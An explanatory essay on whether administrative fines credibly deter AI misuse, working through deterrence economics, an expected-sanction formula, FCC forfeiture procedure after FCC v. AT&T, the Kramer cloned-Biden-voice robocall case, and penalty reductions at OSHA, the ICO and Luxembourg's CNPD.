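# How credible is administrative enforcement as a deterrent to AI misuse?

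## Deterrence, and what makes a threatened penalty credible

Administrative enforcement is action by a government agency, rather than a criminal prosecutor or a private claimant, to punish or stop a breach of law. Examples include a data-protection authority fining a company for mishandling personal records and a telecoms regulator ordering a carrier to block illegal calls. The agency usually investigates, makes the accusation and proposes a fine. In many systems it also decides the case, and the target can then challenge the decision in court. Other agencies have to ask a court to impose the penalty.

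Criminal prosecutors must meet a higher standard of proof, but they can seek prison sentences. Private claimants sue over their own losses and keep what the court awards them. Often more than one of these routes is available for the same conduct. IOSCO's *Credible Deterrence In The Enforcement Of Securities Regulation* (2015), a paper by the international association of securities regulators, reports that authorities in India, Hong Kong and Australia can choose among criminal, civil and administrative proceedings against market misconduct.

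In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economic theory, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain the need for public enforcers by the fact that victims don't always know whom to sue. A customer whose supplier breaks a contract knows, but someone who breathes polluted air may have no idea who caused it, so the state has to find out. Many harms from AI look more like pollution in this respect.

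Regulators face two kinds of AI cases, misuse and harmful deployment, which involve very different parties. AI misuse is the use of an AI system by a person or firm to do something unlawful or harmful. For example, a political consultant might clone a candidate's voice and phone voters with the wrong polling date. Harmful deployment is a company's release or operation of an AI system in a way that breaks the law or injures people. For example, a chain of shops might run a face-recognition system that mistakes ordinary customers for known thieves, leading staff to throw them out. The consultant may be hard to trace and have little money, while the chain has a registered address, a bank account and a name its customers know.

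A regulator who fines a company hopes to deter future offenses. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, distinguishes general deterrence, the effect of the threat of punishment on people who might offend, from specific deterrence, the effect of punishment on the person punished. Nagin warns that specific deterrence may not occur in a given case, since there are good reasons to doubt that punishment always discourages reoffending. A fine can also deter others without deterring the company that was fined. A company that bargains its fine down to almost nothing has learned that the threat was empty, while rivals who saw only the press release may still fear it.

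### Certainty, severity and speed

Most modern work on deterrence starts from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, Becker (1974) applies the economic theory of choice to lawbreaking. He argues that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker meant this to cover tax evasion, white-collar offences and traffic violations as well as robbery, so it extends fairly easily to regulatory breaches.

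Call the gain from the offence Y, the probability of conviction p, and the punishment F, expressed in money. The utility that the offender can expect is then

EU = p × U(Y − F) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

The offender keeps the gain Y minus the punishment F with probability p, and otherwise keeps all of Y. Raising p or F makes the offence less attractive. If he is risk neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters to him, his expected payoff is Y − pF, and the offence is worth committing whenever Y is larger than pF. A one-in-ten chance of losing $1 million would then deter him as much as a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10 million.

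Becker shows that raising the probability of punishment deters more than an equal percentage increase in its severity only if offenders like risk. If they dislike it, severity has the greater effect. Judges and criminologists have long held that certainty matters more, and Becker takes this as a sign that offenders, on balance, like risk. Nagin's explanation seems more useful for companies. Being caught brings its own harms, such as censure and lost standing, which depend far more on whether the offender is caught than on the size of the sentence. His review, which covers research on street crime, police and prisons rather than regulated firms, concludes more narrowly that certainty of apprehension is what deters. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence*, a US Justice Department summary, also plays down severity, but it takes the point from an earlier essay by Nagin, so it is not independent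 evidence.

Even on this view, getting caught must have a consequence, which Nagin says can be modest but must be unpleasant enough to matter. If an agency finds every violator but collects no penalties, the certainty of being caught does little to deter.

Speed is the least studied of the classic elements of deterrence. Faster imprisonment may not deter more, because a person might sensibly prefer to get the sentence over with. But as Nagin notes, someone who owes a fine always gains by paying later. A company that fights a fine in court for five years has free use of the money during that time unless the fine accrues interest.

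### Why a larger fine does not make up for a poor chance of payment

In theory, a regulator that catches few violators can compensate by fining them more, because the expected penalty is pF, the probability of detection times the fine. Polinsky and Shavell give a rule, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, that the fine should be h/p, where h is the harm. If a breach does $30,000 of harm and is penalized 3% of the time, the fine should be $1 million. Becker argued that if offenders are risk-neutral, the cheapest policy is to push p towards zero and F as high as possible, because investigators cost money and raising a fine costs nothing.

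F is limited by what the violator can pay, and a fine above that limit adds nothing to the threat. The chance of detection can fall toward zero, but the largest payable fine cannot rise to match, so the rule fails where it is needed most, against violators who are hard to find and have little money. Some who could pay will hide what they own. Polinsky and Shavell mention transfers to relatives or related companies and money moved offshore. They calculate that an agency that audits claims of poverty should set the fine for a false claim at the original fine divided by the chance of an audit. If the original fine is $1 million and the agency audits one claim in five, the fine for a false claim would be $5 million, which the violator may also be unable to pay.

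High fines can also lower the probability of punishment. Becker conceded that judges or juries may refuse to convict when the punishment looks excessive, which would make a severe, rarely used penalty less cost-effective than it first seems. Polinsky and Shavell add that people regard very high sanctions for minor harm as unfair. If a small breach already draws the maximum, the penalty also gives a violator no reason to stop short of a large one.

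Settlement also weakens the threat. A target settles only if the deal is better for him than the expected result of fighting, so every voluntary settlement leaves him with a lighter penalty than the law nominally threatened. Polinsky and Shavell think the state may be able to offset this by raising sanctions, though what people can pay limits how far sanctions can rise.

Enforcement mistakes also weaken deterrence. Suppose an agency wrongly clears a share A of the violators it investigates and wrongly penalises a share C of the innocent. The expected cost of breaking the law then exceeds that of obeying it by (1 − A − C) × pF. If A is 20 percent and C is 10 percent, the deterrent is only 70 percent as strong as it would be without mistakes. Punishing the innocent weakens deterrence just as letting off the guilty does, because a company that may be fined either way has less to gain from obeying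 the law. This matters for AI wherever the law is unclear about what a developer must do.

A partial solution is to punish the risky act instead of the harm it causes. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the authority can fine a firm for storing chemicals in a substandard tank, or wait and fine it for a spill. Suppose that releasing an untested system carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of doing $10 million of damage. If the agency were certain to catch the breach, a $100,000 fine for skipping the tests would match the expected harm. A fine imposed only after the damage would have to be $10 million, which a small developer may not have. But punishing the act requires the agency to know in advance which acts are dangerous.

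### Credible threats

The discussion so far has assumed that the penalty is imposed with probability p. Whether the target should believe the threat is a separate problem, and the economist Thomas Schelling gave it its classic treatment in 1960. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recalls that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two founders of modern game theory, credited Schelling with first pointing out the importance of being able to make a firm commitment.

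Some threats need no commitment, because the person making them would want to carry them out anyway. Threats that would also hurt the person making them are harder to make credible. They are meant to prevent an act, so once the act has happened, carrying them out no longer serves that purpose and still hurts the threatener. Regulators are often in this position. After the harm is done, a company may offer to pay a tenth of the penalty today, while litigating for the full amount would take years, tie up scarce lawyers and risk a court annulling the whole decision. Accepting the offer may be sensible, but a company that can predict the agency will accept expects to pay only the tenth, and that weakens the deterrent.

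In Schelling's sense, a threat is credible when the target believes that the threatener will want to carry it out when the time comes, or will be unable to back down. An agency can make its threats more credible by leaving itself little discretion, such as by publishing a fixed scale of fines, or by starting with a small daily charge that mounts until the company complies. Its greatest advantage is probably that it will handle similar cases repeatedly. A regulator that expects a hundred such cases has a reason to spend more on one than that case alone is worth, because the other ninety-nine companies are watching.

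Regulators use "credible" more loosely. For IOSCO, deterrence is credible when rational people decide against misconduct because the prospect of detection, investigation and punishment outweighs the benefit. Under that definition, credibility depends partly on the size of the penalty. A $50,000 fine that is sure to be imposed for a breach worth $5 million is credible in Schelling's sense but not in IOSCO's. The distinction matters because raising a fine that is too small can make it deter, but usually won't help if people don't believe the fine will be imposed.

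A threatened penalty can fail to deter because the agency cannot carry it out. The law may not cover the conduct, the offender may be abroad or anonymous, or the agency may have no staff who can work out what a model did.

A threatened penalty can also lack credibility because the agency is unwilling to impose it. The agency may have the power and the evidence but prefer to settle, give a warning or spend its budget elsewhere. The politicians it answers to may want the case dropped. Outsiders find this unwillingness harder to see than a missing power, but a company's lawyers can look at what the agency did with its last ten cases.

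In other cases the agency is able and willing to act, but the target has nothing to lose. He may be judgment-proof, with too few reachable assets to cover a penalty, or he may be ready to fold one company and open another. Richer parties can gain similar protection by acting through someone who cannot pay. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if the authority fines only that agent, he and the better-off principal behind him jointly escape part of the fine. Their remedy is to fine the principal. In the cloned-voice case, that means fining whoever hired the consultant, if the law allows it.

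### The expected sanction

A single calculation can hold most of this. Nagin observes that the certainty of punishment is itself a chain of conditional probabilities, one for each stage of the process. For an administrative penalty the chain runs:

S = d × a × f × c × F

Here F is the announced amount, which is often only what an agency proposes to impose before the target has responded. The agency detects the breach with probability d and acts on a detected breach with probability a. A share f of the announced amount remains in the agency's final order, and the agency collects a share c of that order. The result, S, is the expected sanction, the average loss a violator should expect when deciding whether to commit the breach.

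In a hypothetical case, an agency announces a $6 million penalty (F). It detects one breach in ten (d = 0.1) and acts on three in ten of those (a = 0.3). The final penalty is half the announced sum (f = 0.5), and the agency collects a twentieth of that (c = 0.05). The expected penalty, S, is then $4,500.

Suppose a thousand people commit the same breach. The agency detects 100 of them, pursues 30, and announces a $6 million penalty against each of the 30, for a total of $180 million. The final orders come to $90 million, and the agency collects $4.5 million, an average of $4,500 for each of the thousand people who committed the breach.

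Delay also reduces the penalty's value, though by much less than the other factors. If the violator pays t years after the breach and could earn an annual return of r on the money, the present value of S is S / (1 + r)^t. At 10 percent a year over four years, $4,500 becomes about $3,070.

Because the factors multiply, doubling any one of them doubles S, but some can increase more than others.

| Factor | Value in the example | S if it rises by 10 percentage points | S if it reaches 100% |
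|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (d) | 10% | $9,000 | $45,000 |
| Agency action (a) | 30% | $6,000 | $15,000 |
| Share surviving to the final order (f) | 50% | $5,400 | $9,000 |
| Share collected (c) | 5% | $13,500 | $90,000 |

Collection (c) has the most room for improvement here because it is the weakest factor. Against a large solvent company, c might be close to 1, and detection would then be the factor to improve. The table also leaves out the cost of improving each factor, and more effort will not help collect a penalty from someone who has no money.

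Raising F does the least good in such a case. In the example, each sanctioned violator pays $150,000. If that is all the violator has, an announced penalty of $60 million still brings in $150,000. The collected share c drops from 5 percent to half of one percent, and S stays at $4,500. Because the factors depend on one another, averages from an agency's annual report can mislead, and a calculation for a particular target should use values that fit that target. Also, c must be a share of money, not of cases, since an agency that collects many small fines but fails to collect a few enormous ones can truthfully report that most of its penalties get paid.

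Polinsky and Shavell stress that people respond to the probability and size of a sanction as they perceive them, and these perceptions can lag well behind a change in enforcement. A lone fraudster who has read about a $6 million fine may overestimate S a thousandfold. A company with good regulatory lawyers will estimate it much more accurately, so if the true figure is low, the company will be harder to deter.

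The formula leaves out several costs that a target bears whether or not it ever pays the fine. The most obvious is legal defence. If the violator in the invented case would spend $200,000 on lawyers once the agency acted, and the chance of the agency acting is d × a, or 3 percent, the expected legal cost is $6,000, which is more than the expected fine. An accusation also drives away customers and makes investors wary, whatever the value of c. These costs matter most to companies that have lawyers to pay and a reputation to protect, and hardly at all to an anonymous caller using a cloned voice.

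An agency can also order a company to stop selling a product. This takes away the future income from the product, which may be worth far more than any fine, and it works even on a company with no money, provided the agency can make the company obey. Polinsky and Shavell treat such orders as incapacitation, the removal of someone from a position to do harm. A fine has to grow as the odds of catching people shrink, but an order to keep a dangerous product off the market should last as long as the danger does, however unlikely the agency was to find it.

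## The steps between an announced penalty and a payment

In that formula, the share of a penalty that survives into the final order and the share that the agency collects each cover several legal steps. News reports tend to call all of these steps "fines". To judge a threat, a reader has to know which step a headline describes and whether the target must pay anything at that point.

In 2024, for example, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, ordered a $6 million penalty over a robocall that played a recorded message in an AI-cloned imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. In June 2026 the Supreme Court explained that such an order compels people to do little.

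### From notice to trial

An FCC penalty starts with an investigation, after which the agency issues a notice of apparent liability. The notice must state which rules the agency thinks the target broke and the facts behind the accusation, and it usually proposes a sum. It contains only allegations, as the FCC (2024) pointed out when it proposed the $6 million penalty. The agency cannot later impose more than the notice proposed, so the announced figure is the maximum under that notice.

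The target can argue in writing that it owes less or nothing. The commissioners then decide whether it is liable and, if so, issue a forfeiture order. "Forfeiture" is the statute's term for a civil fine. The order resembles a court judgment, with findings of fact, legal reasoning and a payment deadline.

In the Supreme Court's *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts described two options for the target of an FCC penalty order. The target can pay and ask a federal appeals court to review the order, which the court does without a jury and on the agency's own record. Or the target can do nothing, in which case the FCC can collect only through a Justice Department lawsuit. The FCC may refer the unpaid order to the department, which has five years from the date of the order to sue but no duty to do so. If it sues, the case starts over in a federal trial court, where the target can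 demand a jury.

| Step | Typical headline wording | Must the target pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of apparent liability | "proposes", "faces" | No |
| Forfeiture order | "issues", "imposes" | No, although the order states a deadline |
| Referral to the Justice Department | Seldom makes the news | No |
| Justice Department suit | "files suit to recover" | Not yet |
| Court judgment | "court enters penalty" | Yes |
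| Consent decree (a settlement) | "agrees to pay" | Yes, on the agreed terms |

Reporters can easily mistake a forfeiture order for a debt. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Alleged coordinator of faked Biden robocall slapped with $6M fine* described the man as "being ordered to pay". The FCC had issued an order, but the law did not oblige him to obey it. Some regulators abroad also need a court at this stage. In Ireland, for example, a judge must confirm data-protection fines.

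### Jarkesy and the threat to agency penalties

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in many civil suits over money. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that this right barred the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial-markets regulator, from penalizing securities fraud through its own in-house proceedings, as it had been doing.

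The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains the Supreme Court's reasoning in *SEC v. Jarkesy*. The remedy mattered most, because a civil penalty punishes a wrongdoer instead of restoring what someone lost, and historically that kind of remedy came from courts that sat with juries. Securities fraud also closely resembles the common-law claim of fraud. The SEC could collect its penalties by garnishing wages without a jury examining the facts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling might call into question more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose civil penalties.

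In 2024 the FCC ordered T-Mobile, AT&T, Verizon and Sprint to pay about $196 million in total for failing to protect customers' location data, which they had sold through intermediaries to companies that offered location-based services. In 2018 news reports had revealed that a Missouri sheriff obtained people's locations by uploading irrelevant documents where the system required something like a warrant. The FCC sent AT&T and Verizon notices of proposed penalties in 2020 and took four more years to issue the orders. All four carriers paid and then appealed, arguing that the agency had punished them without a jury. One appeals court agreed with AT&T, but two others rejected the same argument from Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint.

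### Why the Supreme Court let the FCC's orders stand

On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court sided 8–1 with the FCC. Roberts reasoned that the agency's orders create no obligation to pay, so they don't settle anyone's legal rights and don't require a jury.

He relied on features of the law that limit the FCC's enforcement power. The FCC cannot seize a target's assets or place a lien on its property. Unpaid forfeitures accrue no interest, and the target faces no penalty for failing to pay. Until the target pays or a court orders it to, the FCC cannot hold the unpaid order against it in any other proceeding. At trial, Roberts wrote, it is "as if the Commission never found any facts at all". The order's only legal effect is to let the Justice Department sue.

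Roberts cited in support a 1915 case about a federal commission that could order a railroad to compensate customers it had overcharged. A customer still had to win a jury trial to get the money, but the commission's report counted as evidence at that trial. The FCC's findings don't carry even that much weight. The Court also made clear that the target may contest the agency's reading of the law at trial, which some lower courts had refused to allow, as well as its account of the facts.

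The carriers had pointed to the statute's language, which says that the FCC "determines" liability and "imposes" a penalty. Roberts answered that such words take their meaning from the scheme around them, and this scheme gives the agency no way to make anyone pay. The carriers also argued that an order has real legal effect because it makes a suit possible. Roberts compared the order to the letter that a worker must get from the federal employment commission before suing an employer for discrimination. The letter doesn't establish whether the employer discriminated.

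The carriers' most practical argument was that a carrier that ignores an order may spend five years with an official finding of wrongdoing against it and never get the trial that could clear its name. They said no carrier wants to "thumb its nose at its principal regulator", so in practice they had to pay and give up a jury trial. The Court rejected this argument. An indictment also damages a reputation, and prosecutors sometimes drop it before trial. Defendants who plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence face a much harsher choice, and the Constitution permits that.

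The carriers' complaint failed in law, but it is decent evidence about deterrence. Four large companies with excellent lawyers paid $196 million that, on the Court's reading, the FCC could not make them pay. They may have misread the law, but they also plainly cared about staying on good terms with the FCC. They still have reason to care after the ruling, because the FCC may raise the facts behind an unpaid order in a later proceeding, as long as the carrier can contest them again. Even with that protection, a company that needs the FCC to approve its licenses may still worry about leaving an order unpaid.

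Justice Clarence Thomas, the lone dissenter, agreed with his colleagues about how the law should work in future but objected that nobody was applying it that way in 2024. The orders told AT&T and Verizon to pay within 30 days, and the FCC's regulations said that penalties "must be paid". The agency had insisted that it could impose them without a jury. Many courts had refused to hear challenges to the FCC's legal conclusions in collection suits, and no carrier had ever had a jury trial in such a suit. The government adopted the position that the two companies had paid voluntarily only after taking more than $100 million from them. Thomas would have given them a chance to respond to the orders with a correct understanding of the law. The majority left open whether they can get their money back.

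### Who will pay now

Few carriers refused to pay before the ruling, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Forfeiture Regime, Clarifying Limits of Jarkesy* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The Congressional Research Service thinks more may do so now. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, predicts that carriers will decline to pay and wait to be sued, because the FCC lacks the resources to bring every case. The Justice Department, rather than the FCC, would have to bring these cases, which if anything strengthens the prediction, since its lawyers have other priorities. Morgan Lewis's *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) expects the department's judgment to matter most in contested cases over large sums.

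Davis Wright Tremaine still counts the decision as a victory for the FCC. The agency can put a company through a long investigation and publish detailed findings against it. The company must then choose between an appeal to a court that defers to the agency and a wait of unknown length for an expensive trial, and many will prefer to settle.

An invented example shows what the choice looks like to a company that cares only about money. It receives an order for $10 million. Its lawyers put the chance of a Justice Department suit at 40 percent, the chance of losing that suit at 70 percent, and the cost of the trial at $1.5 million. Refusing to pay then costs, on average,

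0.4 × (0.7 × $10 million + $1.5 million) = $3.4 million

If those costs come due five years from now, and the company can earn 10 percent a year in the meantime, they are worth about $2.1 million today. Paying the $10 million at once makes sense only if good relations with the FCC and a clean reputation are worth almost $8 million to the company. They may well be worth that much to a national carrier, but they are probably worth very little to a political consultant who holds no FCC license.

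Targets of other agencies can make the same calculation. According to one brief to the Supreme Court, at least eleven other federal statutes have similar procedures. Under one of them, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can assess a penalty against a hydropower operator, but if the operator hasn't paid within 60 days, the agency must go to a court that examines the facts and the law afresh. The Energy Department and the Department of Health and Human Services have comparable powers. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could let agencies bring these suits with their own lawyers, which would remove the Justice Department's veto. Some commentators expect these suits to add little work for the Justice Department anyway.

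### Steve Kramer and the cloned Biden voice

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, 9,581 potential voters were sent calls in which a voice that sounded like Biden's told them to "save your vote" for November. The FCC's forfeiture order, *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024), describes how Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and an acquaintance, a street magician, produced the recording for $150 with software from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs. Kramer then had a calling firm send it out under the phone number of a local Democratic organizer who knew nothing about it.

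The FCC penalized Kramer for displaying a false phone number. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids sending misleading caller information with intent to defraud or cause harm, regardless of what the caller says. The agency treated the cloned voice as evidence of intent and as a reason for a heavier penalty. If Kramer had displayed his own number, the FCC would have needed a different law.

The FCC reached the $6 million figure by multiplying $2,000 by the 3,000 calls its staff had checked. The $2,000 was double its usual $1,000 per call for mass spoofing (faking caller ID), because Kramer had acted deliberately and done serious harm. The legal maximum was $14,067 per violation, so the full 9,581 calls could in theory have produced a penalty of about $135 million. In earlier cases, the agency had reasoned that going above $1,000 per call would be unlikely to achieve more.

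The FCC adopted the notice on May 23, 2024. Kramer confirmed by email that he had received it but never gave a substantive reply. The commissioners adopted the forfeiture order for the full amount on September 26 and released it four days later. Then-FCC chair Jessica Rosenworcel attached a statement warning future robocallers that "we will find you and you will pay".

The FCC fined him and gave him 30 days to pay. Under the order, the case "may be referred" to the Justice Department if he missed the deadline. The FCC was firmer with the press, saying that an unpaid fine would be "promptly referred", according to Government Technology, but neither phrase commits the department to sue.

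New Hampshire had meanwhile charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. He told the jury that he wanted to give the country a wake-up call about AI, and he argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had refused to sanction it. The jury acquitted him in June 2025. He did not appear in court for a separate lawsuit brought by the League of Women Voters, and on November 21, 2025, a federal judge entered a default judgment against him. The judge awarded three voters $7,500 each and banned him from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country. Kramer told reporters that he would not pay, according to Insurance Journal's *Political Consultant Whose AI Robocalls Mimicked Biden Defies Court Order*. He has also refused to pay the $6 million.

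Of those two sums, only the $22,500 is a court-ordered debt, and private plaintiffs won it.

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued Kramer. Press coverage through the autumn of 2026 mentions no suit by the department. For example, the Associated Press' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026) recounts his acquittal, fine and civil damages but no such suit. Reporters could have missed a filing, and the department has until late September 2029 to sue.

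If the government sues, it will have good evidence. Kramer told FCC and state investigators in a recorded interview that he had picked the organizer's number deliberately. His acquittal doesn't protect him, since the state's charges were different and carried a higher standard of proof. But a new jury would have to decide his intent without giving any weight to the FCC's findings.

The Justice Department has pursued this type of case before. Its *Department of Justice Files Suit to Recover Forfeiture Penalty* announced a suit against Scott Rhodes, a Montana man whom the FCC had penalized $9.9 million over 4,959 spoofed robocalls. Its *Federal Court Enters $9.9M Penalty and Injunction* reports that the department won a judgment for the full amount. A robocaller therefore can't safely assume that no suit will come. But Thomas's dissent lists a 2022 ruling in the Rhodes case among those that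 denied defendants a full fresh trial, so the next such suit will be harder to win.

The FCC's willingness to pursue these cases is also uncertain. Brendan Carr, its current chair, voted for the Kramer notice in May 2024. But in October 2026 the agency was considering a conservative group's request to let political callers use AI voices in unsolicited calls to cellphones. The request concerns a different statute, and granting it would not have excused Kramer's false caller ID.

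### Lingo Telecom, which settled

Lingo Telecom, the phone company that put many of Kramer's calls onto the network, took the opposite course. American carriers must digitally sign the calls they originate and include a grade that shows other carriers how far to trust the caller ID. An "A" means the carrier knows the customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. Lingo gave an A to 3,978 of the New Hampshire calls. Its customer, Life Corporation, a client for 16 years, had certified that the numbers were in order, and Lingo did not check further.

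In May 2024 the FCC proposed a $2 million penalty against Lingo Telecom. The agency settled for $1 million on August 21, less than three months after releasing the notice. Under the terms in FCC's *In the Matter of Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), Lingo had to appoint a senior compliance officer and write new procedures for signing calls. It admitted the facts about how it had signed the calls at issue, but only for the purposes of FCC civil enforcement. Any breach of the agreement counts as a separate violation of an FCC order, and the FCC can extend the agreement by 12 months for each breach.

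Besides reducing Lingo's penalty, the FCC ended the investigation and promised not to use the affair to challenge the company's fitness to hold FCC licenses unless new evidence turned up. That promise would mean nothing to Kramer, but a phone company depends on its standing with the FCC.

The government is much more likely to collect Lingo's $1 million than Kramer's $6 million. Lingo gave up any right to appeal and accepted the sum as a debt to the US Treasury, according to a note on Mondaq, *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*, so the government can presumably collect without first persuading a jury that the company broke the rules. Five weeks after the settlement, Rosenworcel wrote of the carrier "ultimately paying" the $1 million, but the agreement let Lingo pay in four installments, according to Baker Botts' *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI*, so most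 of the money may not yet have arrived.

### How the FTC gets money

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer-protection agency. Its broadest power is to enforce a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which covers false claims about AI products. The FTC cannot get a civil penalty for a first breach of that ban, but it can order the company to stop or ask a court to do so.

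The FTC can seek penalties when a company breaks an FTC order that already binds it, or knowingly breaks one of the agency's specific rules, such as the Telemarketing Sales Rule. Congress has also authorized penalties under particular statutes, including the one on children's online privacy. The FTC can also notify companies of past decisions that condemned a practice, then seek penalties from any recipient that knowingly continues it. The maximum was $53,088 per violation in 2025. A court has to order the payment, and the FTC must normally offer the case to the Justice Department before filing it alone. *Jarkesy* makes little difference to these cases because the FTC never had the power to impose fines in-house.

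Refunds used to fill much of the gap. For decades the FTC sued directly in federal court under Section 13(b), which allows permanent injunctions, and judges also ordered defendants to return the money they had taken. Scott Tucker, a payday lender ordered to repay $1.27 billion, challenged the practice in the Supreme Court. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the justices held unanimously that the power to seek injunctions does not include the power to seek money.

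The FTC can still win refunds under Section 19. If the company broke a specific rule, the agency can sue for refunds directly. If the company broke only the general ban, the process can take years, because the FTC must first win an in-house order against it and then show in court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

If a start-up sells an AI "lie detector" that doesn't work, and no specific rule covers its advertising, the quickest thing the FTC can force on it is an order to stop claiming that the product works. Refunds take longer unless the start-up agrees to them in a settlement. If the start-up repeats the claim after the order, each violation can bring a penalty. The financial threat becomes strong only with a second offense, so it does little to deter a start-up that plans to close before then.

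A rule against a specific practice exposes violators to penalties for a first offense. For example, the FTC has had a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies since April 2024, so a fraudster who clones the voice of a bank's staff risks penalties without having broken an earlier order.

A dollar figure in an FTC announcement is much closer to being enforceable than one in an FCC notice, because it normally comes with a settlement or a judgment. When the FTC sues, its complaint usually names no figure. The Justice Department's *United States Files Complaint Against Illegal Robocall Telemarketers and Telecommunications Service Providers*, for example, announces a joint case with the FTC in a California federal court over millions of robocalls, and at that stage the defendants owed nothing. Even after a settlement or judgment, the target may pay far less than the announced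 figure. In one telemarketing settlement for $3.38 million, the FTC agreed to suspend part of the judgment once the defendants, who could not afford it, had paid $7,500.

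## How and why penalties are reduced before they become final

The share of an announced penalty that survives, written f in the formula for the expected sanction, depends on more than how tough an agency is. Some agencies discount by formula and then bargain. Others propose a sum, hear the target's objections and decide the sum was wrong. Judges annul fines and new governments drop them, often after the agency has issued its final order. For simplicity, f includes those losses too, so that the collection factor c measures only the failure to collect what the target still owes.

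Most of the evidence comes from older fields than AI, such as workplace safety and data protection, where agencies have longer records.

### Formulas and bargains at OSHA

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace-safety agency, cites employers for hazards such as unguarded roofs. It issues too many citations to deliberate over each amount, so it uses a formula that starts from the gravity of the hazard and takes off percentages for factors such as the employer's small size or good faith. The legal maximum is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one, according to ISHN's trade-press report *OSHA penalties won't increase in 2026* (2026). Actual amounts are much lower. *How OSHA actually calculates penalties*, from the commercial data site FastDOL, counts 16,920 serious citations in the first three months of 2026. About 5,200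 carried no penalty, and the rest averaged $4,169.

For hazards with the highest gravity score, the median penalty was $4,965, exactly 30 percent of the maximum. This suggests a standard 70 percent discount, which OSHA's policy gives employers with up to 25 workers. OSHA applies this discount before proposing a penalty, so it lowers the announced figure F but does not affect f.

The bargaining that follows lowers the penalty, f. An employer can meet OSHA officials informally and settle. The Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favors stronger regulation, found in its *OSHA Discount on Danger Report* that OSHA routinely cut penalties in these settlements in exchange for a promise to fix the hazard immediately. It blamed the agency's thin budget and the limits of its statute, which lets an employer who contests a citation in good faith leave the hazard unfixed until the case ends.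 If OSHA held out for the full $4,965, people might keep working on the unguarded roof for a year or more.

The trade clearly benefits the workers on that roof, but it does less to deter employers OSHA hasn't inspected yet. If prompt repairs usually earn a further 40 percent off, an employer risks a penalty of about $3,000, and only if an inspector comes. The employer also gets the discount for doing what the law already required.

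### British Airways and Marriott

In July 2019 the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that it intended to fine British Airways about £183 million. Hackers had altered the airline's website so that it copied customers' card details to a site they controlled. The ICO also planned to fine the hotel group Marriott about £99 million over a breach in the systems of Starwood, a chain that Marriott had bought. In October 2020 it fined British Airways £20 million and Marriott £18.4 million.

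| Step | British Airways | Marriott |
|---|---|---|
| Intended fine | £183m | £99m |
| New starting point | £30m | £28m |
| After 20% off for mitigation | £24m | £22.4m |
| After £4m off for Covid-19 | £20m | £18.4m |
| Share of the intended fine that survived | 11% | 19% |

In 2020, the ICO cut British Airways' proposed fine by £163 million. It took off £153 million by abandoning its original calculation and starting again, £6 million because the airline had acted quickly, warned its customers and cooperated, and only £4 million because of the pandemic.

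ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020) explains the restart. Staff had calculated the intended fine using an unpublished Draft Internal Procedure, which gave a guide amount based on a company's turnover. The intended fine of £183 million was 1.5 percent of British Airways' 2017 turnover of £12.2 billion. The airline argued that applying an unpublished procedure was unlawful. The ICO agreed not to use it in this case and worked instead from the legislation and its published policy. It still considered turnover relevant, and it denied that the £183 million had influenced the new figure. *British Airways data breach* (Hagedorn, 2020), a law firm's note, concluded that abandoning the procedure was probably the main reason for the cut, though the airline had also supplied new facts about the breach.

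British Airways also had some leverage over the timetable, because the ICO must impose a penalty within six months of announcing its intention unless the company agrees to an extension. The airline agreed to one, then complained that it had been given no genuine choice.

The ICO's policy let it increase British Airways' fine to deter other companies, but it added nothing, partly because it knew of no widespread bad practice that a higher fine would deter. It also lowered the fine because press coverage had alerted other companies to the risk and because the affair had hurt the airline's reputation. That reduction is reasonable if the aim is to impose a set amount of harm on the company, since bad publicity is part of the sanction. The Covid-19 reduction is harder to defend. The ICO found that the fine would cause British Airways no financial hardship, and Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty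 notice* reports that it reached the same view of Marriott. Yet it took the same £4 million off both fines, which makes the reduction look symbolic.

In Professional Security's *ICO fines British Airways £20m, not £183m*, Aman Johal, a lawyer for victims of the airline's breach, called the reduction a "significant climb down". His clients had claims against the airline, but the fine did come to less than 0.2 percent of its turnover. The reduction seems to me to reflect poor preparation more than a loss of nerve, since the ICO had announced a figure that it then could not defend.

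The remedy is to publish the method for calculating fines before applying it. On October 1, 2020, two weeks before the British Airways decision, the ICO issued draft guidance that made turnover the stated starting point for its fines. Hagedorn warned clients not to expect every later fine to be reduced as British Airways' had been. But other companies could see that a well-argued objection had saved the airline £163 million.

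### Amazon's €746 million

Luxembourg's data-protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, then a record under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Amazon had used personal data to target advertising without asking for consent, relying on a clause that permits some uses in a company's "legitimate interests". A lower tribunal upheld the decision in March 2025, according to Paperjam's *€746m fine*. On March 12, 2026, the higher Administrative Court annulled the fine.

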